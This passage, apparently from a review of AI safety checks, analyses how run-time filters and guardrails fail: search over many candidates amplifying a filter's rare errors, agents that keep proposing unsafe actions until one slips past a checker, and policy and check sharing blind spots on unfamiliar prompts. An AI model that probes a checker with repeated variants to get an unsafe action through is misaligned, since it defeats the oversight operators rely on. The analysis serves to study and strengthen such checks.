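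A safety check's rare mistakes can become common in the output when a system searches for high-scoring responses. In a toy problem from Wachi and colleagues, a filter accepts one unsafe candidate for every 39 safe ones, but the reward model's errors vary five times as much on the unsafe ones. The share of returned responses that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate per prompt to 99.96% with 8,192, because the highest-scoring candidate is then almost always unsafe. Their theory covers independent samples. They suggest that a step-by-step search guided by the scores might amplify errors more strongly, but did not test this.

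Agents that revise rejected actions create a similar risk. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a loop in which a checker evaluates each proposed action before the agent executes it, and the agent receives feedback and proposes another if the action is rejected. If a checker misses 10% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes five different unsafe actions has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. The operator also has to decide what happens when the checker fails to respond or the agent runs out of attempts.

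Stricter checks block more harmless responses. Suppose 2% of a chat model's responses are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. It blocks 6.7% of all responses, and nearly three-quarters of the blocked responses are harmless.

A check also needs a safe alternative to choose. The guarantee for single responses in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* requires at least one safe candidate, and the diabetes shield could not compensate for a policy that proposed poor actions. A chat program can always refuse, but a moving car may have no safe action left by the time a check rejects its plan. Wider margins make this more likely because they rule out more plans.

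### Are errors in training and checking independent?

Defenders of combining a trained policy with a run-time check can reply that neither has to be perfect if they fail on different inputs. If the policy gives a harmful answer to 10% of hazardous prompts and the check independently misses 10% of harmful answers, only 1% of hazardous prompts get a harmful answer that the check misses.

Shared weaknesses can remove most of this benefit. Suppose 90% of hazardous prompts have familiar wording, and the policy and the check each fail on 2% of them. On the other 10%, which have unfamiliar wording, each fails 80% of the time. Each therefore fails on 9.8% of hazardous prompts overall. If their failures were independent, about 1% of hazardous prompts would lead to harm. The actual rate is 6.4%, nearly all of it from prompts with unfamiliar wording.

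InferenceGuard provides some indirect evidence that training and search complement each other. The untrained Alpaca model went over budget in 70.5% of responses. Safe RLHF training alone reduced this to 24.1%, and search alone reduced it to 9.0%. If search had removed the same proportion of failures from the trained model, about 3.1% of responses would still have been over budget, but the measured figure was zero. Training may help search by supplying more safe candidates. However, the experiment can't detect mistakes that the cost model makes in both stages.

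The language-model experiment by Wachi and colleagues, described earlier, is more direct evidence that errors interact, because the harm from the filter's mistakes depended on which reward model ranked the candidates. However, the experiment tested a filter paired with a reward model, not a run-time check paired with a trained policy.

A check's errors are more likely to be independent of the policy's when the check uses information that the policy lacks. The diabetes shield adjusted its predictions to each new patient while the policy stayed fixed, and *VLSA*'s layer uses depth measurements and explicit geometry. But the layer relies on a vision-language model to identify the obstacle, and an unusual object could cause both that model and the policy to make mistakes.

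None of these experiments measured whether the policy and the check fail on the same unfamiliar inputs. To find out, a developer could have people label the policy's responses to new kinds of prompts, then compare the check's miss rate on the harmful ones with its miss rate on harmful responses to familiar prompts.
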